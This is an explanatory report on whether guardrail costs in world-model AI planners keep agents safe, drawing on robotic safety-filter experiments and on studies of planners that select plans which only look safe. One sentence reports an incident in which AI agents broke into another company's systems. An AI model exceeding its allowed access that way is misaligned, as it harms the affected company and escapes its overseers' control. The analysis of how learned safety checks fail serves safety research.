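# What robotic safety-filter failures imply for guardrail costs over general AI world models

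## What is a guardrail cost, and how does it resemble a robot's safety filter?

A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of the environment from the current state and a proposed action. An agent with a world model can predict the results of its actions before taking them. Some researchers expect general-purpose AI agents to work this way, and they think it offers a way to make those agents safe. Designers add a fixed penalty for harmful outcomes, called a guardrail cost, to the agent's objective, and the agent then rejects plans whose predicted outcomes incur the penalty. The best-known advocate of guardrail costs is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was chief AI scientist at Meta, and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to build agents around world models.

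Robotics has a similar design called a safety filter, a separate check between whatever is steering a robot and the robot's motors. The filter replaces any proposed action that it predicts will lead to failure and lets the rest through. Traditional filters relied on equations of motion that engineers wrote by hand. Newer ones rely on learned world models, which brings them close to what LeCun proposes, and researchers have run them on real robots and counted the failures. How far those counts apply to general agents depends first on how similar the two designs are.

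### The planning loop

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets off a table without spilling any. The same task can illustrate a planner, the search procedure at the centre of the design in LeCun's (2022) *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The planning loop runs roughly as follows.

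1. **Observe.** Cameras and joint sensors deliver a reading x.
2. **Encode.** A neural network compresses the reading into a latent state, s₀ = Enc(x). This is a compact internal description of the situation, and every later step works from it and never from the raw images.
3. **Imagine.** The planner proposes a sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on. The world model predicts the latent state that follows each one, sₜ₊₁ = Pred(sₜ, aₜ), feeding every prediction back in as the starting point for the next.
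4. **Score.** A cost function assigns each predicted state a number, with low numbers for good states, and the planner adds the numbers up.
5. **Improve.** The planner alters the sequence to bring the total down and returns to step 3, until it stops finding improvements. If the model and the cost are both differentiable, it can calculate which small change to each action would lower the total. Otherwise it can fall back on tree search or other methods of trial and comparison.
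6. **Act.** The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and throws the rest of the plan away. Then it observes again and the loop starts over.

Control engineers have used this scheme for decades under the name model-predictive control, as LeCun notes. In his version, the agent learns the world model and part of the cost from experience. Replanning after each action lets the agent tolerate some error, because a new camera image corrects a prediction that has begun to drift. But the correction comes too late if the first action does the damage, as when the arm jerks the bag upwards and throws the sweets into the air.

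### LeCun's cost module and the later guardrails

The 2022 paper is a position paper that reports no experiments, and it proposes a whole cognitive architecture. The part that matters for safety is the cost module, which turns a latent state s into a single number that LeCun calls energy and likens to discomfort. Two components make it up:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Designers hard-wire the intrinsic cost (IC), which measures how bad a state is right now. LeCun's examples of bad states for a robot include excessive force on the joints, dangerous heat and a low battery. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds the violation of hard-coded behavioural constraints. But the intrinsic cost also includes drives unrelated to safety, such as a legged robot's urge to stand up or curiosity about new situations. It also includes social drives, such as finding human pain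 unpleasant. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour might otherwise collapse or drift towards something bad.

TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which predicts future intrinsic cost. The agent stores past states and the intrinsic cost that followed each one, and it trains the critic to reduce the squared difference between predicted and actual cost. The planner needs this prediction because it can simulate only a limited number of steps ahead.

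Each component is in turn a weighted sum of smaller terms:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)  and  TC(s) = v₁TC₁(s) + … + vₗTCₗ(s)

Another module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v for each task, so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times. The word "immutable" therefore applies only to the terms, and the equations let the configurator reduce the weight on a safety term almost to zero. An implementer could easily set a minimum for those weights, but the paper does not require one. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes criticizes the intrinsic cost itself, which he thinks nobody yet knows how to write.

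Two years later, LeCun (2024) called the safety terms a guardrail objective in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard. He defined it as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety" and separated it from the task objective, which measures the distance to the goal. In the diagrams, the task cost applies to the final predicted state, while the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. A plan that reaches its goal through an unsafe state should therefore score badly even if the end state looks fine.

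In the same slides, LeCun extends the scheme in two ways. Because the world is not fully predictable, the model can produce several possible futures for one action sequence, and the planner can optimise for the average or the worst case. Planning can also run at several levels of abstraction, each with its own guardrails. In his example of travelling from an office at New York University to Paris, the upper level plans a trip to the airport and a flight, while the lower level plans how to get down to the street and into a taxi.

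### What LeCun and AMI Labs claim for the design

LeCun has presented this architecture as a safety measure from early on. The Harvard slides call for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Developers of today's language models instil limits by further training, which makes bad outputs less likely, but a planner that minimises an objective containing a guardrail has to take the guardrail into account every time it plans.

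In *World Models*, a talk at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun (2026) listed "controllable and safe" among the properties of the agentic systems his company is developing, along with hierarchical planning and the ability to do new tasks without prior training. AMI Labs uses the same phrase on its website and promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails". The intended uses include industrial process control and healthcare.

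These are best read as design goals. The Brown slides support the planning half of the proposal with robot experiments, but the diagram for one of them, a system called DINO-WM, has no guardrail term. Its only cost is the distance between the predicted final state and the target. The company is also young. Its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said in September 2026 that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a digest of a TechCrunch report.

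LeCun argued in Seoul in October 2026 that objective-driven systems could assess safety constraints before they act, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). He conceded that this is not simple to achieve but maintained that engineering can solve it. He takes the same view of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, which he blames on "leaky" sandboxes, as Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

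### A worked example

How exactly do the task cost and the guardrail cost combine? LeCun's slides leave this open and state only that the planner minimises both. The 2022 paper adds its cost terms together with weights, which suggests the simplest version:

total cost = task cost + λ × guardrail cost

Here the weight λ (lambda) is how many extra units of task cost the designers would accept to avoid one unit of predicted harm. The guardrail cost is the sum over all predicted states in the plan.

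Suppose the planner has narrowed its search to two ways of lifting the bag. In Plan A, the gripper grabs the closed end and pulls up fast. This completes the task, so the task cost is 1, but some sweets will probably fall out, so the guardrail cost is 0.3. In Plan B, the gripper first moves round to the open end. This is slow and leaves the bag below its target height when the plan ends, so the task cost is 4, but the guardrail cost is 0.

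With λ = 5, plan A totals 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 and plan B totals 4. The planner picks A and the sweets spill, although the guardrail worked as specified. With λ = 20, plan A totals 1 + 20 × 0.3 = 7, so the planner picks B. The choice flips at λ = 10. So far, this shows only that designers should set the weight high.

If the world model wrongly predicts that the sweets stay inside the bag under plan A, perhaps because its training data included few bags gripped by the closed end, the predicted guardrail cost of A is 0. Because the weight λ multiplies this zero, A's total is 1 however large λ is. Plan B's total is still 4, so the planner always picks A.

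A very high weight also lets small prediction errors in the guardrail cost outweigh real differences in the task cost. Suppose the model predicts plan A correctly but assigns a guardrail cost of 0.2 to plan B, which is actually harmless. At λ = 20, plan B totals 8 and plan A totals 7, so the planner goes back to plan A, which spills.

Some of LeCun's wording suggests a stricter arrangement. The Brown slides describe guardrail objectives as implementing safety constraints, and a true constraint would not trade harm against progress. The planner would discard any plan with a guardrail cost above some limit and choose among the rest. That removes the need to pick λ and rules out plan A in the first version of the example, but not in the second, where A's predicted cost is zero. If the limit is tight and the model's predictions are noisy, the planner may also find no plan that qualifies.

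### How a safety filter decides

The filter that Nakamura and colleagues built begins with a failure set, the states that the designers have declared unacceptable. For a mobile robot avoiding a pillar, an engineer can define this set geometrically as every position closer to the pillar's centre than the pillar's radius. Nobody can write such a formula for spilled sweets in a camera image, so the researchers labelled images by hand as failures or non-failures and trained a small classifier on the corresponding latent states. For a latent state z, the classifier returns a number ℓ(z) that is negative if z is in the failure set and positive otherwise.

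The filter must also detect when failure has become unavoidable, because once sweets are on the table it is too late to prevent the spill. After a sharp enough tug on the bag, there is a moment when all the sweets are still inside but no arm movement can keep them there. The filter detects this moment with a safety value, V(z), which measures how close the system will come to the failure set even if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable.

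In one simulated task, the robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. In a recorded sequence where the red blocks fell, the safety value turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip, but the classifier registered a failure only at step 28, when they lay flat.

The safety value comes from an equation that defines the value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it. Control theorists call this a safety Bellman equation, and in its discounted form it reads:

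V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ E[V(z′)] }

It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- z′ is the next latent state, which the world model predicts from z and an action a.
- E[V(z′)] is the average safety value of that next state, for world models that produce several possible futures. With a model that makes a single prediction the average drops out.
- maxₐ selects the action with the best result. This is the "as safely as it can" in the definition.
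- min{ … } takes the worse of two numbers, the margin now and the best margin still attainable later. A comfortable present therefore cannot make up for a disastrous future.
- γ (gamma) is a discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1, that mixes in some of the present margin. It is there for a mathematical reason: with it, repeated application of the equation settles on one unique solution.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the bag looks fine at the moment, with ℓ(z) = 0.8. If the best available action leads to a state with value 0.6, then V(z) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.62, and the situation is safe. If the arm has just tugged too hard and even the best action leads to a state with value −0.5, then V(z) = 0.08 − 0.45 = −0.37, so the safety value is negative even though the bag looks as good as before. The discount blurs the boundary a little. When the best action leads to a state with value −0.05,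 V(z) = 0.08 − 0.045 = 0.035, which is slightly positive even though the current state leads to failure.

No computer can solve the equation exactly for latent states with hundreds of dimensions. Nakamura and colleagues approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The trials take place inside the world model, which avoids many real spills, but errors in the world model carry over into the safety value. The researchers state that any assurance extends only as far as the data used to build the world model and the classifier.

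In operation the filter follows a simple switching rule. At each step it takes the proposed action, asks the world model for the next latent state ẑ, and looks up the safety value:

- if V(ẑ) > ε, the robot executes the proposed action;
- otherwise the robot executes the action of the backup policy, which is the behaviour that the same training produced for keeping V as high as possible.

The threshold ε (epsilon) could in theory be zero, but engineers set it higher to allow for numerical error and delays. The researchers used 0.4 in the block simulation and 0.3 on the real arm, where the filter ran 15 times a second. When a human operator gripped the bag by its closed end and pulled up sharply, the filter took over and the sweets stayed in. When the operator moved the bag from side to side with the same grip, the filter only slowed the motion. It did not intervene when the operator lifted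 the bag by its open end.

### The two designs compared

The guardrail cost and the safety filter both compress observations into a latent state, predict the latent state that an action will produce, and apply a numerical test for harm to that prediction, not to the actual outcome. They can also share components. The world model in the sweets experiment was DINO-WM, which LeCun presents in the Brown slides as an example of planning with a world model. The kind of prediction error that made every weight fail in the worked example would also make a filter fail, because a filter allows a harmful action if its predicted result has a high safety value.

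A guardrail cost differs from a safety filter first in where it is applied. It is part of what the planner minimises, so a search through very many candidates is apt to find those that the model has wrongly scored as harmless. A filter checks one finished proposal at a time, from a source that may not have been optimised to pass it. This difference is only partial, because training the filter's safety value also involves a search, the maxₐ in the equation, for actions that the model rates as safe.

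The two tests also differ in how they account for the future. A guardrail cost covers only the states within the planning horizon, so a plan that ends just after the tug that makes a spill inevitable, with the sweets still in the bag, incurs no cost. In LeCun's architecture, the critic has to cover what happens afterwards, but it is the trainable half of the cost module, so the promise of immutability does not apply to it. The critic also computes something different from a safety value. It predicts later cost from what followed similar states in memory, whereas a safety value indicates whether any course of action can still avoid failure.

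Safety must also be weighed against completing the task. In the block simulation, Nakamura and colleagues compared a robot policy trained with a tuned penalty for toppling blocks with the same policy behind their filter. The penalised policy toppled a block in 18 of 50 trials. It lifted the green block every time, having learned to do so even when that meant a violation. With the filter, the robot toppled a block in 10 of 50 trials and still completed every lift. Fifty trials make this suggestive at best. The penalty also only loosely resembles a guardrail cost, because it shaped a policy during training instead of guiding a search at the moment of action. Filters can also perform badly on both safety and the task, as did an alternative the researchers tested that estimated the risk of a violation differently. At its stricter setting, it left 70 per cent of trials unfinished and still let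 blocks fall in 22 per cent.

When a safety filter refuses an action, it can switch to a backup policy, which is learned in the same training as the safety value. A planner with a guardrail cost has no backup policy, so if every candidate scores badly, it returns the one that scores least badly. The candidates may include stopping or waiting, which would be good enough in many situations, but the design doesn't ensure that a safe option exists or that the search will find it.

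Another gap between guardrail costs and safety filters appears only in the full 2022 architecture. Because planning is slow, LeCun gives the agent a second, reactive mode, in which a trained policy maps the latent state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. The agent learns such policies by imitating its own earlier plans. No guardrail checks its actions in this mode, so it has only the caution that the policy learned from those plans, whereas a safety filter checks every proposed action regardless of how it was produced. In the Brown slides, LeCun describes AMI Labs' systems as planners, so the company may not intend to use the reactive mode where safety is at stake.

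| | Guardrail cost | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | Predicted latent states | Predicted latent states |
| Where it sits | Inside the planner's search | After the search, on a finished proposal |
| Origin of the test for harm | Designers fix it in advance | Engineers write it or train it on labelled failures |
| View of the future | States up to the planning horizon, with a trained critic for the rest | Whether failure is still avoidable from the predicted state |
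| Relation to the task | May be traded off through a weight | Threshold that ignores the task |
| Response to a bad score | The planner looks for a cheaper plan and takes the cheapest it finds | The backup policy takes over |
| Actions chosen without planning | Not covered | Covered |

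## What has the robotics record shown, and what can it prove about general agents?

Safety filters built on learned world models prevent many accidents. Their failures are hard to judge without this context, because a filter that misses one spill in four may still be much better than no filter.

### What the filters have achieved

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed, can steer left, steer right or go straight, and must avoid a round obstacle. This system is simple enough for a computer to calculate the exact safety value, so they could check their filter against it. The filter used camera images, the car's heading and a world model trained on 2,000 random drives. It wrongly rated 0.3 per cent of states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. A comparison filter with access to the car's true position and equations of motion did about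 as well (1.1 and 0.8 per cent). The learned backup policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where escape was possible, and the comparison policy did so from 246.

The bag of sweets was a harder test. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of clean lifts and 150 of spills. The lead author spent about two and a half hours marking the frame at which each spill began. The team then tested the filter on two robot policies trained to imitate people. One had learned a bad grip from demonstrations in which the researchers had secretly sealed the bag so that nothing could fall out. Without the filter, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 lifts and often lost most of them. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15. Three of those spills were a single sweet, and the fourth was 24 per cent of the bag. The filter did not hinder the other policy,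 which had learned a good grip and dropped one sweet in 15 lifts with or without it.

Later work has improved on this. Nakamura (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replaced the abrupt switch to a backup policy with smoother corrections and doubled the rate at which robots completed their tasks. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compared four filters on a real robot arm that uses a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When conditions matched the training data, all four rescued many throws that would have missed. A review of robotic manipulation, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), calls such filters "indispensable empirical safeguards" but notes that they lack strict guarantees.

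### How far the evidence reaches

These results come from simulators and laboratory arms, with small models trained on little data. The image encoder in the sweets experiment has 14 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Cao and Bansal trained on 1,500 simulated drives, 3,000 simulated arm movements and 500 real ones. Their 480 hardware runs were 120 recorded movements, each replayed under four filters. None of these teams left a filter running for months in a home or a factory, so there are no accident rates from everyday use.

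*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works and describes how a model's error leads to harm. An error in the latent state or the prediction changes the estimated costs of plans and therefore their ranking, which changes the action and causes the harm. Many errors don't affect the later steps. If the model mispredicts the colour of the bag, for example, the planner still picks the same plan. The survey calls an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant choice, such as which plans count as feasible or which one ranks as safest.

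The early links are well supported, mostly by simulation. Wang and colleagues cite work in which errors in learned dynamics made a policy's real safety cost differ from the predicted one, and work in which agents trained under explicit constraints still broke them while exploring.

The last links in the chain are much weaker. Studies of real systems often record a collision or an anomaly but not the predictions that came before it, so nobody can tell whether the world model, the cost function, the timing or the motors were at fault. In one experiment, a world model helped detect unexpected forces on a real quadcopter, but it was not established that detection came early enough for recovery. None of the evaluation resources in the survey covers the whole chain from the model's internal state to physical harm, timely intervention and the rollback of faulty updates.

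The survey also warns that safety claims do not carry over unchanged between settings with different time margins, participants or kinds of contact. A filter's results with sweets, good or bad, therefore do not show whether a filter would work for a self-driving car or an agent that books travel.

### Why robots are a favourable case

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that a filter can keep its chance of accepting a hazardous action below a level that the designers choose. The proof needs several things to be in place, and robotics experiments usually supply them:

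- **A named failure set.** Engineers can say in advance what counts as failure: a collision, a spill, a toppled block.
- **Labelled failures.** Someone can look at a recording and mark where it went wrong. In the proof, the label records something more demanding, namely whether the backup policy could still have recovered after the action.
- **A short horizon.** The backup policy has to avoid failure for a fixed number of steps and end somewhere it can stay safe. In robotics this usually takes seconds. The simulated drives that trained the car's world model lasted five seconds at most, and Nakamura and colleagues cut imagined drives off after 1.25 seconds to keep them close to the training data.
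- **A known backup action.** The robot can slow down, let go or back away, and engineers can check that this works.
- **Repeatable trials.** Researchers can put the bag back on the table and lift it again. They can therefore collect test hazards that are statistically interchangeable with the hazards the filter will meet in use, which the proof requires.

An agent that orders drugs for a hospital might cause a shortage that appears six weeks later, and the records may not show which order caused it. Refusing to order is not a safe backup action, because patients need the drugs. Nobody can rerun the same period to see whether a different order would have helped. Some general agents are better placed, such as a coding agent, which can often test a change on a copy of the system before touching the original. But an agent that is supposed to work anywhere cannot count on having all five conditions.

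### From robots to general agents

The case for expecting similar failures in general agents runs as follows:

1. A guardrail cost judges predicted states, not actual outcomes.
2. In robots, prediction errors have made judgements of this kind miss hazards.
3. A general agent will face such errors at least as often as a robot does.
4. So a general agent's guardrail cost will miss hazards too.

Premise 1 simply describes the design.

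Premise 2 has good experimental support, because in simulation researchers can change the dynamics while keeping everything else fixed. Cao and Bansal added a slippery patch on which a car moved 1.5 times as fast as its world model had learned, and the existing filters failed to prevent a crash. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a world model predicted that a car entering an unfamiliar hazard would jump to a safe spot.

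Prediction errors can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on drives that never turned right, and the resulting filter rated a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. A general agent's world model would presumably fail to predict some escape routes and some hazards, so its filter would block some safe actions and allow some unsafe ones. The guardrail cost could also miss a hazard that the model predicts perfectly, if nobody wrote that hazard into the cost, but that would be a specification error and the inference does not depend on it.

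The argument depends most on premise 3, which has the least evidence behind it. None of the experiments here ran a general agent with a guardrail cost and counted the hazards it missed, so the premise is inferred from the conditions general agents face. They meet more kinds of situation, deal with people who react to them, and have to predict further ahead. Errors accumulate over longer predictions. If each prediction step has a 99 per cent chance of getting the safety-relevant facts right, and errors are independent and never cancel out, the predictions for a 25-step plan are right 78 per cent of the time, and those for a 500-step plan less than 1 per cent of the time.

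This calculation is too pessimistic, because real agents observe and replan as they go. LeCun's hierarchical planning would also help, because it needs fewer steps. But the guardrail would then have to detect harm from a coarse description such as "fly to Paris", which may leave out the detail that makes the trip dangerous.

### Objections to the inference

One could object that robot models have too little data for their mistakes to be good evidence about a model trained on a large part of the world's video and text. The sweets experiment offers some support for this. The filter had trained only on red Skittles bags on a wooden table, yet it also prevented spills from green and purple bags and on a black tablecloth. It failed on two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags and have different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder, pretrained on a large collection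 of images, represented all the bags as similar, while the dynamics model, trained on 1,300 recordings of a single product, could not predict how a stiffer bag would move. If that is right, the component with plenty of data generalised and the component with little data did not, as one would expect if more data would fix such failures.

The results in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) bear on whether a more general system also makes better safety judgements. The researchers trained a single filter to enforce constraints written in English, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. The filter used a large pretrained vision-language model to interpret each scene. In a simulated task of moving a block past obstacles, it cut collisions with forbidden objects from 76 to 46 per cent of runs, but task success fell from 100 to 40 per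 cent. In a separate test, the collision rate doubled from 26 to 52 per cent when the scene contained objects the filter had not been trained on. Unfamiliar colours caused no similar problem when the robot had to stack three blocks in a set order.

These numbers give little hope that a pretrained model will fix the problem by itself, but they are weak evidence that scale won't help. The filter based its judgements on a safety value, not a world model's predictions, and its safety training covered only a few simulated tasks. A version given exact object positions also collided in 46 per cent of runs, so poor vision cannot be the whole explanation. Tabbara and colleagues also asked eleven vision-language models to spot violations in still images. The most accurate overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, caught 56.4 per cent of them, though newer models may well do better.

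Better average prediction may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues cite research in which a model's accuracy in predicting the next step did not track how well it controlled a system. A larger model could improve on thousands of ordinary situations and still get a rare but important one wrong.

In the long run, the most important objection may be that a general agent could reason about its own errors. It could notice that a drug order is unlike any it has handled, look for more information, ask a pharmacist, or choose a plan that it can reverse. The robots in these experiments had much cruder options, so there is good reason to doubt that general agents would repeat their failures in the same proportion. But the agent first has to recognise that something may be wrong, and it has no cue to do so when it is confidently wrong. These abilities also supplement the guardrail cost rather than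 form part of it. If safety depends on them, designers have to test them separately and can't attribute that safety to the fixed cost terms.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

The weaker of the two claims that the inference can support is that a guardrail cost does not guarantee safety by itself. This claim needs only premise 1 and the possibility of a harmful prediction error, and the robot experiments show that such errors happen in real learned models. It holds whether general agents make these errors more or less often than robots do. Refuting it would require showing that the model's errors stay within safe bounds in every situation the agent might meet. Mootz and colleagues prove a more modest guarantee, which allows a small chance of error and comes from calibration data and a reliable backup policy, not from the planning architecture. LeCun's phrase "by design" is therefore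 too strong if he means that safety is guaranteed, but reasonable if he means that designers have a definite place to put their safety rules.

The strong conclusion is that guardrail costs will fail often enough or badly enough at scale to make general agents unsafe. This is a claim about rates. Suppose a guardrail misses only one hazardous plan in 10,000, and the many copies of an agent consider a million hazardous plans in a year. If they carry out every plan that passes, they will carry out 100 hazardous plans that year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the results are, such as wrong hotel bookings or wrong prescriptions.

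Current robot experiments are too small to measure rates like this. Even 15 lifts in a row without a spill would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true spill rate as high as 18 per cent. Showing that a guardrail misses fewer than one hazard in 10,000 would take about 30,000 hazardous trials without a miss. The robot trials are also too few for anyone to extrapolate their failure rates to general agents.

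A better test would apply the same guardrail to increasingly large world models and give them an increasingly broad range of tasks. Researchers would log each predicted state, the cost the guardrail assigned to it, the chosen action and the actual outcome, to separate prediction errors from other faults. If the rate of missed hazards kept falling as the models grew, even on the broader tasks, the strong conclusion would look doubtful. If the rate levelled off above what the intended use can tolerate, that would supply the missing evidence for the strong conclusion.

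## Will a planner find plans that only look safe?

How often a guardrail misses a hazard depends partly on how the agent chooses its plans. If the agent picked plans at random, the guardrail would miss a hazard only when the world model happened to be wrong about that plan. A planner instead compares thousands of candidates and keeps those with the lowest predicted cost. Some of these are good plans, but others have a low predicted cost only because the model is wrong about them. Selecting a plan because of the model's error is called model exploitation. It can happen whenever a planner searches with an imperfect model, even without an attacker or any intention to cheat.

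*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model safe if it never ranks the worse of two policies above the better one. By this definition, a model can get every cost wrong and still count as safe. That isn't enough for a guardrail with a fixed limit, because a model that underestimated all harm by the same amount would rank every plan correctly and still let harmful plans under the limit.

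### How luck adds up in a large search

Suppose a guardrail rejects every plan with a predicted violation above zero, and every candidate plan has a true violation of 3 units. The model's errors are independent across candidates and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A candidate looks safe only if the model underestimates its violation by at least three standard deviations, which has probability p = 0.00135. The chance that at least one of N candidates looks safe is then 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

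| Candidates | Independent errors | Half the error variance shared | Independent errors, half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 74% | 17% | 1 in 1 million |
| 9,000 | over 99.9% | 34% | 1 in 110,000 |

In the first column of results, the model's accuracy stays the same and only the number of candidate plans grows. With 9,000 candidates, about 12 unsafe plans should pass.

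Real errors are correlated, because similar plans lead through similar states, so a model that is wrong about one plan is probably wrong about similar ones. This lowers the figures, as the next column shows for candidates that share half of the error variance. But when the shared part of the error is large and makes plans look safer than they are, many unsafe plans pass together.

The last column shows what a better model might achieve. Its figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never happen. A learned model may instead be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places.

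The example also assumes that the search contains no safe plan. A real search usually contains some, which the planner may choose. But designers add guardrails because some harmful plans are quicker or easier than safe ones, as when jerking the bag of sweets upwards lets the arm avoid a detour. The planner picks the plan with the lowest task cost among those that look safe, which favours any harmful shortcut the guardrail has missed.

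### An experiment on released world models

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this kind of selection goes wrong. They tested three world models that other groups had released: DINO-WM, the model from the sweets experiment; LeWM, which LeCun co-authored; and JEPA-WM. Their main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM), which works as follows:

1. Sample 300 action sequences from a probability distribution.
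2. Predict where each sequence leads, and score it by the distance between the predicted final state and the goal.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost, and refit the distribution to them.
4. Repeat for 30 iterations, then return the mean of the final distribution as the plan.

This adds up to 9,000 candidates. Each round samples around the best candidates from the previous round, so the search can reach plans that 9,000 independent random draws would almost never include.

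Most benchmarks report only whether the agent eventually succeeds, with replanning along the way. Tian and colleagues instead executed the plan from every search iteration in a simulator, always from the same starting point, to see whether further search had improved the plan or ruined it. They call a plan "adversarial" if it succeeds in the model's prediction but fails in the simulator.

The clearest case was the Wall task, in which an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. Over 148 problems, the success rate rose to 56 per cent after 11 iterations, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling throughout. In one example, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

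The table gives results for the three tasks the researchers studied most closely. The adversarial rate is the share of problems that the plan from some iteration solved but the final plan did not.

| Task and model | Success at best iteration | Success after 30 iterations | Adversarial rate | Success after 30 iterations with the round-trip check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, DINO-WM | 56% | 39% | 52% | 76% |
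| Cube, LeWM | 68% | 64% | 16% | 79% |
| TwoRoom, LeWM | 80% | 77% | 7% | 81% |

Exploitation was common but far from universal across 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven had adversarial rates between 14 and 68 per cent. The highest rate came from a different planner, MPPI, which averages over samples and gives more weight to those with lower predicted costs. The other six lost at most 8 per cent of the problems they had solved, and DINO-WM lost none on two tasks.

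The researchers tested what the planner was selecting on by executing 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and comparing their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, on average 85 per cent of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates reflected a difference in true cost. At iteration 20 the figure was 44 per cent, and the rest was model error. Early in a search the candidates differ a lot in quality, so a low predicted cost is evidence of a low true cost. Later, the model predicts that all the remaining candidates end near the goal, and the differences between their predicted costs are mostly error.

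Scores based on the model's own outputs barely distinguished failed plans from successful ones. Tian and colleagues tested several, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing, and the best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube. The planner had selected these plans because their predicted endings looked like success, so the endings looked normal.

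Limiting the actions to the range of the training data cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 37 per cent but left it at 16 per cent on Cube. Most of the actions on Cube were already ordinary, and the model mispredicted the result of combining them.

### The round-trip check

As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose checking a plan's predicted states against its actions. They trained a small network to infer which action led from one latent state to the next. During planning, the network infers the actions from the predicted states, and if these differ from the actions in the plan, the planner adds a penalty to the predicted cost.

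The world models predict one state for every five actions, and many different sequences of five lead to the same state. Moving left and then right, for example, can end in the same place as moving right and then left. The network therefore cannot recover the individual actions, only their sum. Recovering the sum gave 76 per cent success on Wall, compared with 64 per cent for a network that tried to recover each action.

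The check lowered the adversarial rate on Wall from 52 to 10 per cent and added at most 3.1 per cent to planning time in the main experiments. With the MPPI planner on JEPA-WM, it raised success from 56 to 94 per cent. Stopping the search early reached at most 56 per cent on Wall, and penalising disagreement among five predictors reached 61 per cent. But the check brought no significant gain for the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and success fell in some of them, in one case from 67 to 52 per cent. Tian and colleagues advise using it only where the test shows a need.

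This result is encouraging for a guardrail because the check makes it harder for a plan to benefit from a prediction that contradicts the plan's actions. But the check can't catch a prediction that matches the actions and is wrong about their consequences. For example, the model could predict that the arm moves exactly as planned and the sweets stay in the bag, when they would really fall out.

### From goal costs to guardrail costs

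The cost in these experiments was the distance to a goal, and there was no guardrail. A guardrail cost might be under less optimization pressure, because the planner can't reduce predicted harm below zero, whereas it can nearly always bring the predicted state a little closer to the goal. But the planner also minimizes the task cost, so it still favors plans with a low task cost and zero predicted harm, including some that the model wrongly predicts to be harmless.

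The Wall result also has an unusual cause, an error in the released training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the video frames but only one unit in the recorded positions. The model learned both, and underestimated by half how far an action changes the position. The adversarial plans used this error, with actions that were too large. When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell to 5 per cent and success rose to 82 per cent. Planning still contributed to the problem, because the search turned the labelling mistake into failed plans. The model had a normal validation loss (its error on held-out data), so it would have passed a standard quality check. The labels also don't explain the failures on Cube, which uses a different model and dataset.

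Replanning hides much of the damage. With the standard Wall settings, which stop each search after 10 iterations, the agent had solved 88 per cent of the problems by its second plan. Replanning helps the agent reach its goal, but it cannot undo a spill caused by the first plan.

### Why a lower prediction error may not help

Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error on held-out data. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, show why this number can mislead. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u and D̂(u) its predicted cost. The planner picks the plan û with the lowest predicted cost, while u* is the plan that is truly best. Then

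D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 × maxᵤ |D̂(u) − D(u)|

The chosen plan's true cost exceeds the best plan's by at most twice the largest error in predicted cost among all the candidates. The factor of two covers the worst case, in which the model overestimates the best plan's cost and underestimates the chosen plan's, both by that largest error.

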